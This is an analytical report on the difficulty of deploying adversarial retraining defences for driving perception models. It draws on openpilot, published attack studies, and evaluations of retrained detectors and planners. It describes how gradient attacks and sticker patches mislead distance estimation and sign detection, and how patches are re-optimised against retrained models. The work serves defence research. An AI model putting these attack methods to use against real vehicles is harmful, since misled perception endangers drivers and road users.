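# Why adversarial defences that retrain perception models are hard to deploy in driving systems

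## What does it mean to defend a car by retraining its perception model?

Adversarial defences for driving systems are methods that keep a car's neural networks accurate when someone has deliberately altered the scene or the camera image. Cars use these networks to find lane markings, vehicles and road signs, and to estimate distances. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, calculated change to an image can make a network give an answer no human viewer would give, and they have since produced the same effect with stickers on road signs. The best-known remedy is to retrain the network on images that contain such changes. In a laboratory, this requires a dataset and computing time. Retraining is more constrained for a car on the road, because its network feeds a controller, engineers have tested the two together, an authority may have approved the result, and everything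 runs on a computer the manufacturer chose years earlier.

### One camera image on its way through the car

openpilot, a driver assistance system from the American company comma.ai, makes a good example because comma publishes the code and explains each release. It keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, and comma's documentation page *Safety* requires the driver to pay attention at all times. An owner fixes a small device with cameras to the windscreen and connects it to the car's electronics, through which it sends steering, accelerator and brake commands.

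The device processes a new image, a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, twenty times a second. The perception model combines this grid with millions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate quantities the car can use, such as the position of the lane lines and the distance to the car ahead. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the correct answer on many example images and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the car uses the same weights for every image, and retraining the model means changing them.

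In the usual design, the perception model passes its output to a planner, which picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds. A controller then converts the plan into steering and brake commands, a hundred times a second in openpilot. The camera's position for the next image depends on how the car has just moved, so engineers call this a closed loop. A perception error can cause a steering movement that makes the next image harder to interpret, or the model can correct the error when it processes the next image.

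comma has gradually folded the planner into the network. In older versions the network predicted the path a human would drive, and a separate, hand-tuned optimiser worked out how to reach it. With *openpilot 0.10*, in 2025, comma removed that optimiser for steering, and also for speed in a setting named Experimental mode. In the other setting, Chill mode, speed still follows a conventional rule based on the car ahead. In *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, comma describes two networks: a vision network, and a small driving policy that outputs the actions and takes account of the last two seconds. The vision network still outputs lane lines and road edges, but only for the driver's screen; its output on the car ahead also serves as a fallback for speed control. So "the perception model" is a tidier thing in a textbook than in a product.

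A separate piece of safety code sits between the networks and the wheels and caps how sharply openpilot may steer or brake. comma sets the steering cap so that a full-strength command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which is meant to give the driver time to react. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma concluded that openpilot's functional safety, meaning its protection against malfunctions such as a jerk of the wheel, does not depend on the neural network, so users are free to change the model. This holds for openpilot because a driver is present, but it does not hold for every car, so retraining is not always a small matter. comma warns in the same post that nobody may count on the system to take an action, only on it not to do something violent. If the network overlooks a stopped car, it commands nothing violent, so the cap lets its output through.

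### What an attacker changes

An adversarial attack is a change to an image or scene designed to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the best-known case in the history of this research, in which Eykholt and colleagues computed a pattern that led a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An attacker can apply such a pattern as stickers, creating an adversarial patch, which is a change confined to one area of the scene but as conspicuous as it needs to be. Eykholt's team optimised the pattern over many views of the sign, at different distances and in different light, because a sticker that works from only one angle is of little use against a moving car.

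Image changes designed to mislead a perception model can cause much larger errors than random noise. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered only the part of each recorded frame that showed the vehicle ahead, and compared the distances that openpilot's network estimated before and after. For vehicles within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while changes computed from the network's gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to increase the error, shifted it by 34.45 metres. With a shift that large, the network would place a car 15 metres ahead at about 50 metres, and a system that sets speed by the gap could accelerate unless a radar reading corrected the estimate. This attacker is more powerful than the one with the stickers, because the attack requires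 full knowledge of the network and a way to edit the video.

### The adversarial training objective

The main retraining defence, adversarial training, has a compact mathematical form. Chen and colleagues and Yan and Yin both write it as a single line, but it is easier to read as two. The first line is the attacker's problem for one image:

$$w_\theta(x,y) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(y,\; f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

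The second is the engineer's problem for all of them:

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; w_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a training image and $y$ is the right answer for it, such as "stop sign". The attacker adds $\delta$, a grid of numbers the same size as the image. The network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is its answer on the altered image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as this answer gets further from $y$.

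The term under "max" limits the size of the attacker's change, $\|\delta\|$, to at most $\epsilon$. Yan and Yin measure this size as the largest change to any single pixel value, so on the common scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 lets every value in the image change by up to 8. "Max" selects the allowed change that produces the highest loss, and $w_\theta(x,y)$ is that loss. In the second line, $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the examples in the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and "min" selects the weights that make the average as small as possible.

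Suppose weights A give an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 5 on the worst altered versions, while weights B give 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training leads to A because it counts only the loss on ordinary images, whereas adversarial training leads to B. The model with weights B does much better under attack but has slightly lower clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images nobody has attacked. Chen and colleagues also name this drop as a possible drawback of the method.

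No formula gives the worst change directly, so engineers search for it. In projected gradient descent, the standard search, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls any value outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats. After several rounds, the algorithm updates the weights. Because the weights have changed, the search starts again for the next batch of images. With ten rounds of search, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

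Chen and colleagues used each of several attack methods to generate 416 stop-sign images or 9,600 video frames, then retrained the networks on those collections. This takes less computation than following the formula, which requires the worst attack on the current weights, but a fixed collection contains only attacks made before retraining.

The limit $\epsilon$ also determines which attacks the training covers. A sticker breaks the limit in the example above because it can change a few hundred pixels by any amount while leaving the others alone. An engineer who wants protection against patches has to train with a different limit, such as "any change, but only inside this area". Someone designing an adaptive attack, which is one made with knowledge of the defence, will look for changes the engineer left out.

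### Two families of defence, two kinds of test

Adversarial training belongs to a family of defences that *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls robust training. This report calls them retraining defences, and they all change the perception model's weights. Li and colleagues contrast them with "robust inference", which covers methods that examine or repair the model's input or check its output. This report calls these frozen-model defences. For example, a median filter smooths out small disturbances in the input image by replacing each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. For lane detection, Li and colleagues list an output check in which a second network judges whether the lane lines found by the main one are real or fake. Frozen-model defences can fail, and they may contain trained networks of their own, but they don't change the perception model that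 the engineers tested. An adapter, a small set of weights added beside the fixed originals, is a borderline case because the original weights stay the same but the network's answers change.

How researchers test a defence matters as much as which family it belongs to. Chen and colleagues tested only offline, running openpilot's network on recorded video and YOLOv8, a common object detector, on photographs of stop signs. These tests measure exact errors in metres or the percentage of signs found, and anyone can repeat them on the same data. But the network's output does not affect what happens next in the recording, so an offline test cannot show whether a 34-metre error in one frame would lead to a collision or whether the following frames would correct it before the car gained any speed.

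In a closed-loop test, the network's outputs move the car, in simulation or on a road. comma ran one for *openpilot 0.11* by starting a simulated car on an empty motorway at different speeds and letting the network settle on a speed. It also runs simulations that push the car a metre off its line and leave the network to steer back. A recording can't show that recovery, because the human driver in it never left the lane. However, a simulator may differ from the world, and comma reports that its earlier networks learned to exploit artefacts of a hand-coded simulator.

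### The frame budget

The perception model has to finish with one image before the next arrives. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, comma states that its model runs at 20 images a second in the car, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each image. At 30 images a second, it would have 33 milliseconds. The driving model can't use all of that time, because openpilot also runs a driver-monitoring network on the same graphics processor.

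Measured by processing time, retraining is the most convenient defence. It changes a network's weights but not its shape, so the number of multiplications stays the same, and Chen and colleagues count no extra processing time for retrained models. Their image filters took about 20 milliseconds a frame, two fifths of the 50 milliseconds openpilot has for each one. They also used a diffusion model, a generative network, to rebuild a clean picture from an attacked one. This took 1 to 2 seconds, during which 20 to 40 new images arrive and a car at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) travels 30 to 60 metres. These timings depend on the processor and on how well the code is optimised, so the filters might become much faster, but the diffusion model would have to run at least 20 times faster to fit within the 50 milliseconds.

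A faster or second processor does not remove the problem entirely. If a filter ran on its own chip, the car could still handle 20 images a second, but every command would reach the wheels 20 milliseconds later. The driving model relies on an accurate figure for steering lag, so comma wrote a program that learns each car's lag while it drives.

### From new weights to a car on the road

Suppose an engineer has an adversarial training method and wants to use it to protect cars that customers already own. The work involves these steps, in order.

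1. **Train.** The engineer runs the training with attacked images until the weights settle. This can be an obstacle because it takes the original network, its training data and a great deal of computing, and a carmaker that bought its perception model from a supplier may have none of these.
2. **Convert.** Software translates the network into a form that the car's chip can execute, often with the weights rounded to fewer digits. This can be an obstacle because rounding shifts some answers, so the network in the car differs slightly from the one in the laboratory.
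3. **Test.** Engineers check the new network alone, then with the rest of the software, then in a vehicle; comma lists software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and in-vehicle tests before each release. This can be an obstacle because new weights can alter any answer, including those that used to be right, and old test results describe the old network.
4. **Approve.** Where the law requires type approval, as in Europe and Japan, an authority has to accept the vehicle design before sale. This can be an obstacle because the authority approved a particular design, and a change to its weights may call for a fresh look.
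5. **Send out.** The manufacturer distributes the new weights, by over-the-air update or in a workshop. This can be an obstacle because cars on the road carry computers of different ages, and comma itself, with *openpilot 0.10*, moved its older comma three device to a separate long-term support track so as to concentrate development on the newer one.

Comma sometimes adds a stage between testing and full release for new functions. Its program for learning steering lag first ran in shadow mode, computing values in customers' cars that the steering system didn't use. Comma checked the data that came back and switched the program on one release later.

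The new driving network of *openpilot 0.11* went into the nightly version, which some users choose to run before the official release, on 19 January 2026. An outside write-up, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates the official release to 17 March, 57 days later. The company that moved at this pace offers its software with no warranty of fitness for any purpose and has customers willing to drive with unfinished versions.

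## How much does retraining protect, and what does it cost?

Retraining adds no processing time per frame, and it needs no extra component to detect suspicious images while the car is driving. Chen and colleagues compared adversarial training with image filters, a diffusion model and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to treat altered copies of an image alike. They called adversarial training "straightforward and effective", partly because it adds no delay, and some of their data supports that judgement well.

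### Distance errors before and after

Chen and colleagues attacked openpilot's distance estimate and a YOLOv8 model set to detect only stop signs. Random noise did the least harm to the distance estimate but was one of the two most damaging attacks on stop-sign detection. They also used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error, and Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size as it goes. Finally, they applied patches to the stop signs using RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt's team, and to the vehicle ahead using CAP-Attack, a program that recomputes the patch for every frame.

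A separate copy of each network was trained on the images from each attack, and one more copy was trained on a mixture containing a quarter of each attack's images. The table gives the average distance error in metres under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on this task.

| Attack in the training images | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 34.45 | 8.49 |
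| Random noise | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| FGSM | 16.83 | 3.97 |
| CAP-Attack | 7.78 | 5.10 |
| Mixture | 5.84 | 1.47 |

With the mixture, a car 15 metres ahead would appear at about 21 metres instead of 49. The remaining six-metre error is about a sixth of the original, but it is still serious at that range. Training on plain random noise achieved most of the same improvement, a result Chen and colleagues do not discuss. The network may have mainly learned to tolerate disturbed pixels in general, and learned less about any particular attack.

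The network trained on the mixture also had the worst average error in the experiment. Under random noise, with the vehicle ahead at 60 to 80 metres, its average error was −43.04 metres, compared with 0.14 metres for the original network. The negative error means the network underestimated the distance. A car 70 metres away would appear to be 27 metres away, and a system that maintains a following distance might brake hard on an open road. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved close-range estimates but made distant ones worse.

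That explanation does not fit all of their results. In the same distance band, the same network erred by only 0.16 to 1.47 metres under the three attacks designed to do harm, and it would be strange for random noise to do about thirty times more damage than an optimised attack. The figure may come from a fault in the run or in the table. Finding out would require repeating the experiment, and an engineer who saw this result in a product could not release the network until then.

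Two features of the test probably make the improvements look larger than they are. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so an average near zero can hide large errors. Chen and colleagues also picked the mixture's training and test frames at random from the same pool. Neighbouring video frames look almost identical, so the network may have trained on near-copies of its test images.

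### Training on one attack and meeting another

Retraining a detector against one attack can make it much worse against another. The stop-sign detector retrained on RP2 stickers scored 40.78 when Chen and colleagues tested it on FGSM images, compared with 72.65 for the original detector. The score is mAP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many signs a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises.

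The two scores may not be comparable, however, because Chen and colleagues do not state that both detectors were given the same FGSM images. The mAP50 scores for the original and retrained detectors may also be different measures under one name. For a detector that looks for one kind of object, mAP50 cannot be lower than precision (the share of its detections that are real signs) multiplied by recall (the share of real signs that it finds). The detector trained on the mixture had a precision of 99.09% and a recall of 97.64% under Auto-PGD, so its mAP50 should be at least 96.7, but the table gives 87.90. Several of the retrained detectors have scores below this minimum, while none of the original detector's scores do.

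Precision and recall are safer to compare. Under FGSM, the sticker-trained detector found 60.40% of the signs, and the original found 61.04%. Precision fell from 89.74% to 67.01%, so about one detection in three was a false alarm, up from one in ten. Training on the mixture raised recall under FGSM to 95.19%.

Retraining on a fixed set of attacked images gives narrow protection because it lowers the loss only on the kinds of change in that set. A network trained on stop signs with stickers can learn to discount odd blocks of colour on the sign and remain just as sensitive to the faint noise that FGSM adds across the whole image.

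Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) proved a related result in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Suppose that training reduces the worst loss inside certain regions of the input space to a threshold, and that the average loss on the training data stays at or above that threshold. Every input inside the regions then has a loss at or below the threshold. Inputs outside them have an expected loss at or above it, because a network does not usually do better on new data than on its training data. So errors concentrate outside the protected regions. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the average loss, and the theorem does not quantify the difference in loss inside and outside the regions.

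One response is to train on many more kinds of attack. *RPF-MAD* (2025), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, argues that adversarial training generalises badly. Its method treats each attack type as a small separate task, so that the network learns to adapt to a new attack from a few examples. In offline tests with digital attacks, it raised accuracy on clean signs by 1.53% and accuracy under attack by 2.64% compared with existing robust training methods. But the method adapts to an unfamiliar attack by updating the weights again on examples of it, so a car would need a second retraining after the attack became known.

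### When the attacker moves second

Chen and colleagues tested each retrained network on collections of attacked images but do not describe recomputing those attacks against the new weights. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who is unaware of the update. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, measured what happens when the attacker learns of the update. They tested an infrared vision-language model, which labels and describes thermal images in words, rather than a driving system.

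Hu and colleagues designed a patch of curved lines, worn on a person's clothing, to make the model label the person as something else. It succeeded in 94.33% of images. They then trained the model on many distorted renderings of the patch, which cut its success rate to 15.33%. When they optimised the patch again, this time against the retrained model, it succeeded in 78.00% of images. This restored about four fifths of the lost success rate without access to the model's weights, although the method requires access to the features that the model computes from each image.

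Hu and colleagues used a mild form of adversarial training. They trained against one patch design and updated only adapters, leaving the original weights fixed. A defence that searches for a new worst-case attack at every training step should hold up better, and some evidence from driving models suggests that it does.

### Retraining a complete driving model

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained two research models, UniAD and VAD, which turn camera images into a planned path. UniAD has modules for tracking, mapping, predicting how other road users will move, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. An attack that does little harm to one module can do much more to the next, so the training algorithm adds noise to every module's input, chosen to raise the sum of all their losses. Every 100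 batches, it also adjusts how much each module's loss counts, to stop some modules from improving while others get worse.

Retraining started from the finished models. For UniAD, it ran for three passes through the data, each taking a full day on a machine with eight data-centre processors. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

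| Model | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, retrained | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| VAD, retrained | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Retraining cut UniAD's planning error by 0.77 metres under attack but raised it by 0.20 metres on ordinary images. It would therefore lower UniAD's average error only if attackers altered more than 21% of the images the model processed. VAD's error fell by only 0.11 metres under attack and rose by 0.35 metres on ordinary images, so attackers would have to alter more than 76% of its images. Simpler forms of adversarial training did worse. With VAD, all four that Zhang and colleagues tried gave larger errors under AutoAttack than no retraining.

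The method did resist attackers who knew about it. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks that add noise between the modules, all aimed at the planned path, which gives the attacker more power than any sticker could. Under these attacks, the original UniAD's error rose to 5.97 metres and the retrained model's to 2.48 metres, about twice its error on ordinary images. The protection weakened but did not collapse as it did in the infrared experiment.

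They also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, adding one fixed noise pattern to every camera image. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The attack lowered UniAD's score from 39.42 to 37.91, and the retrained model scored 38.86 under the same attack. VAD's score fell from 37.72 to 25.64. Its retrained version scored 35.39 according to the paper's table but 26.87 according to its text, so retraining recovered either about 81% of the loss or about 10%.

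There are other reasons to be cautious about this test's results. Under attack, the retrained UniAD succeeded in 27.41% of emergency-braking scenarios, while the original managed 14.54% without any attack. Retraining against noise is unlikely to have nearly doubled the model's braking skill, so much of the variation between runs may be due to chance. Both models drove poorly to begin with. Zhang and colleagues did not report the retrained models' closed-loop scores without an attack, which a manufacturer would need first, and they list tests on real vehicles as future work.

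The closest later studies do not fill that gap, because neither retrains a model against image attacks. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) put UniAD and VAD, with their published weights, through closed-loop tests based on more than 500 real driving segments. The models' scores dropped notably when simulated cars cut in or braked suddenly, but the adversary was other traffic rather than an altered image. *AD$^2$* (2026) tests end-to-end models in closed loop under attack and calls open-loop evaluation insufficient, but the defence it proposes is a detector.

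### The loss in ordinary driving

A drop in accuracy on unattacked images matters more in a car than its size suggests. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Ordinary training easily reaches 96% accuracy on it, while a prize-winning form of adversarial training reached 89%, so the error rate rose from 4% to 11%.

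Part of the loss may come from networks that are too small. Lechner and colleagues cite a proof that a network needs roughly as many weights as training examples to fit those examples. The proof also shows that the network needs roughly that number multiplied by the size of each input to fit them smoothly, meaning that a small change to the input cannot cause a large change in the answer. Their driving images had 160 by 48 pixels in three colours, or 23,040 values each. Taken literally, the proof means a network would need about 23 million weights to fit a thousand such images smoothly, and their largest driving network had 7.7 million.

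Lechner and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects driving, using a network that predicts the curvature of the road. They trained versions with attack limits from 0 to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and each version steered a simulated car 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Larger networks coped better with heavy adversarial training, but no version drove safely at the higher limits. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night, which were missing from the training data. Across 456 models and three robot tasks, Lechner and colleagues judged that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

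Lechner and colleagues found similar results in 2021 with a real robot that followed a person at a distance of about a metre. Adversarial patterns could make the conventionally trained robot crash, but it performed best in real use. The versions proven immune to those patterns performed significantly worse.

These experiments are several years old, and their networks were tiny by current standards. Since larger networks lost less, the loss may be smaller today. Retraining might also help in bad conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced the planning error by 0.15 metres on average when they added effects such as frost, snow and sensor noise to the images. But simulated frost on a familiar scene is an easier test than a season missing from the training data, so their result does not outweigh the failures in autumn and at night.

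### How common are real attacks?

The documented attacks on cars' perception systems that are easy to find are demonstrations by researchers. In one, the security company McAfee misled the sign-reading camera in two Tesla models from 2016, and reported this in 2019 to Tesla and the camera's maker, Mobileye. Neither company announced a plan to fix the existing cars, although Mobileye said newer cameras dealt with the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), which also describes research rather than an attack on a car in use.

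Malicious attacks may still have happened unnoticed, because a car that misreads an altered sign behaves much like one that misreads a dirty sign, and a crash investigator would look for an attack only if they suspected one. But if such attacks were frequent, some would probably have been discovered, because a physical attack leaves a sticker behind.

### A break-even rule

A manufacturer can weigh these costs and benefits with a simple comparison. Let $c$ be the number of ordinary crashes per million kilometres with the original weights, $a$ the number of attacks a car meets over the same distance, and $q$ the probability that an attack causes a crash. The expected number of crashes is then $c + aq$. Retraining raises ordinary crashes by $r$ and cuts the crash probability per attack by $\Delta$, so the new total is $c + r + a(q-\Delta)$. The new total is lower exactly when

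$$a\,\Delta > r .$$

The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose that a fleet has one ordinary crash per million kilometres and that retraining raises this rate by 2%, so $r$ is 0.02. An attack causes a crash 5% of the time with the original weights and 1% of the time with the new ones, so $\Delta$ is 0.04. Retraining then prevents more crashes than it causes if cars meet more than 0.5 attacks per million kilometres. For a million cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, that threshold is 7,500 attacks a year in total. If attackers adapt and their attacks cause a crash 4% of the time with the new weights, $\Delta$ drops to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 30,000 attacks a year.

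If the same fleet met ten attacks a year, retraining would prevent only 0.4 crashes a year, even if attackers did not adapt. One additional ordinary crash a year would outweigh that benefit. The fleet has about 15,000 ordinary crashes a year, and that total would vary by more than a hundred from year to year by chance alone. Counting crashes therefore could not show that the new weights were safe enough to make retraining worthwhile.

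The rule's weakest point is that it assumes a fixed attack rate. Every car with the same weights has the same weaknesses, so one published sticker design could work across a whole fleet, and the rate could rise from ten attacks a year to thousands within weeks. The rule also counts all crashes equally, although an attacker may choose a place where a crash does the most harm. If retraining made ordinary driving safer, $r$ would be negative and retraining would be worthwhile even without attacks. A manufacturer worried about a sudden wave of attacks could keep retrained weights in reserve, but only if it had already tested them with the rest of the car.

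## Why can a retrained network upset the rest of the car?

A retrained network needs testing with the rest of the car because engineers tuned the planner and controller with the old network running, and some of those settings compensate for the old network's errors. The new network can have a smaller average error and still make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, because its errors occur at different times or in a different direction.

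### Settings that fit the old errors

Suppose a network underestimates every distance by 10%, and engineers set the car to follow 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), the controller keeps the estimated gap at 37.5 metres, so the true gap is 41.7 metres. Test drivers like this gap, so the engineers keep the setting. If a retrained network then estimates distances correctly, the same controller holds a true gap of 37.5 metres, and updated cars follow 4.2 metres closer than the test cars did.

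Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe this problem for machine-learning software in general. A model that takes a miscalibrated signal as input usually adapts to the miscalibration, so correcting the signal can suddenly make the model worse. They sum up the wider problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They base this on experience running such software and do not measure the size of the effect.

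The principle also applies to parts of the car outside the camera system. Suppose a car combines distance estimates from a camera, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the camera a weight of 0.2 and the radar 0.8, and its typical error is 0.9 metres. If retraining doubles the camera's error at long range and nobody changes the weights, the combined error there rises to 1.1 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone.

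The timing of errors matters as well as their size. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) uses a simulated driving system whose planner receives an object only after the software has tracked it for four frames in a row. A rule like this removes false objects that last three frames or fewer. Suppose an old network reports a non-existent obstacle in 100 frames an hour, but never in more than three in a row, so the planner receives none of them. A retrained network does so in only 50 frames an hour, but in ten runs of five. The planner now receives ten false obstacles an hour and may brake for each, even though retraining has halved the false alarms in an offline count.

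Engineers can look for dangerous errors before a release. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a method that models the mistakes a particular object detector plausibly makes, then searches each scene for the ones that push the planner towards breaking a safety rule. The error model describes only that detector, so engineers would have to refit it after retraining.

### Braking for a gap that is long enough

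Chen and colleagues recorded a 43-metre underestimate of distance, which may come from a fault in their experiment. An error that large could make a car brake unnecessarily on a motorway. A car travelling at 25 metres a second, 70 metres behind another at the same speed, has a true gap of 2.8 seconds. With this error, its controller would receive a distance of 27 metres, or 1.1 seconds. A controller set to hold a gap of 1.5 seconds would then brake, even though the true gap is almost twice its target.

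How hard the car brakes depends on how the error develops. A simple controller might set the acceleration $a$, in metres per second squared, with this formula:

$$a = 0.1\,(d - 1.5\,v) + 0.3\,\dot d$$

Here $d$ is the distance reading, $v$ is the car's own speed, and $\dot d$ is the reading's rate of change. The first term corrects the gap and the second reacts to closing speed. The values 0.1 and 0.3 are made up for this example.

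If the error is already 43 metres when the controller starts following the car ahead, and stays constant, $\dot d$ starts at zero and the car brakes at about 1 metre per second squared. A driver might mistake this for lifting off the accelerator. The car drops back until the measured gap is 37.5 metres and the true gap is 80.5 metres, then returns to its old speed.

If the error instead grows from zero to 43 metres over two seconds, the distance reading falls as fast as if the car ahead had almost stopped. Solving the formula in small time steps gives braking of 3.2 to 3.7 metres per second squared throughout the two seconds. The car slows by about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour) on an open road, and a driver close behind has to brake too.

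An offline test would score the second case better, even though it causes harder braking. Its average distance error over the two seconds is about half that of the first case, which is 43 metres.

### Negative flips

Averages also hide which cases a new network gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flips for test images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse. Simple bookkeeping links both to the error rate, with every quantity a share of the test images:

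$$\text{new error rate} = \text{old error rate} + \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips}$$

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because new errors (negative flips) can offset newly correct answers (positive flips). Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips and no change in accuracy.

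A more robust network can still fail under attack on images that the old network classified correctly. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) simulated updates to seven published classifiers built to withstand attacks by replacing each with a more robust one. They recomputed the attacks against every network. In each update, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images lost the protection they had before. In one case, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.30% of the images lost their protection, which implies that 7.20% gained it. An attacker could concentrate on the images that lost protection.

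Engineers can reduce negative flips by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's, especially on images the old network got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no change in accuracy. But the term applies only to ordinary images. When Angioni and colleagues used it on their robust classifiers, negative flips on ordinary images fell, but protection against attacks often dropped sharply. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. Their own method, which combines a similar term with adversarial training, preserved the protection in that case but cut the share of images that lost protection only from 5.25% to 4.85%.

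These classifiers sort small photographs into ten classes and differ in design. A driving network retrained from its existing weights might flip fewer answers. But the share of negative flips can't be smaller than the drop in accuracy. If accuracy on ordinary images falls from 96% to 89%, as in the CIFAR-10 example that Lechner and colleagues give, at least 7% of the images must be negative flips. On the road, flips would also come in groups, because neighbouring frames look alike. If a new network misses a lorry in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next several, and a four-frame rule cannot fill in an object that is missing for that long.

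### When the car's motion changes the next image

In a closed loop, an error in one frame moves the car, so the camera takes the next image from the wrong place. Suppose a network has a small steering bias that pushes the car sideways at $b$ metres a second. It also steers back towards the centre of the lane, more strongly the further away the car is. If $e$ is the car's distance from the centre and $k$ is the strength of the correction, the distance changes at this rate:

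$$\frac{de}{dt} = b - k\,e$$

The car settles where the two effects balance, at $e = b/k$. If $b$ is 0.2 metres a second and $k$ is 0.5 per second, the car settles 0.4 metres off centre. This is safe because a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If retraining weakens the correction to 0.2 per second, the car drifts towards an offset of 1 metre and, starting from the centre, crosses the line after about nine and a half seconds.

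An offline test would give both networks the same score. The human driver in the recording stayed near the centre, so $e$ is close to zero in every frame and the test measures only $b$. Adversarial training might well weaken $k$, because it makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image, and a 20-centimetre drift from the centre changes the image only slightly.

### Do offline scores predict driving?

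Offline tests are much cheaper than closed-loop tests, so researchers have repeatedly checked whether they are good enough. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then counted how many trips it completed in a town and weather it had not been trained on. Of two networks with similar offline errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

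Schreier and colleagues tested 16 object detectors in CARLA, all feeding the same planner. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for complete driving models on two benchmarks. The offline benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned four-second path on collisions, progress and other measures, but the recorded traffic doesn't react to that path. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in CARLA, where other vehicles do react. Eight models had results on both. For seven models, they also checked an older offline measure, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded path.

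The table gives the correlations without their signs, so 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Wang and colleagues compared rankings, while the others measured how closely the points followed a straight line.

| Study | Offline score | Closed-loop score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, front and side cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
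| Schreier and colleagues | Object detection score | Driving score | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance from the recorded path | Driving score | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM total | Driving score | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM collisions only | Driving score | 0.45 |

The side cameras in Codevilla and colleagues' recordings pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled those from a car that had turned away from its path. Adding these images to the test nearly doubled the correlation, probably because the test then measured something like $k$ as well as $b$.

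Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.36 appears to be a miscalculation, since the seven models in their table give about 0.14. With so few models, neither number differs reliably from zero. Their 0.90 is much stronger evidence for offline testing, but offline and closed-loop results still diverged for SafeDrive. It had the best collision score of the eight models and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small errors build up. A model that is slightly too slow for four seconds loses about 2% on NAVSIM's progress measure, but on a full route it can miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. A retrained network that underestimates distances could also do better offline than in closed loop, because a car that hangs back rarely hits recorded traffic.

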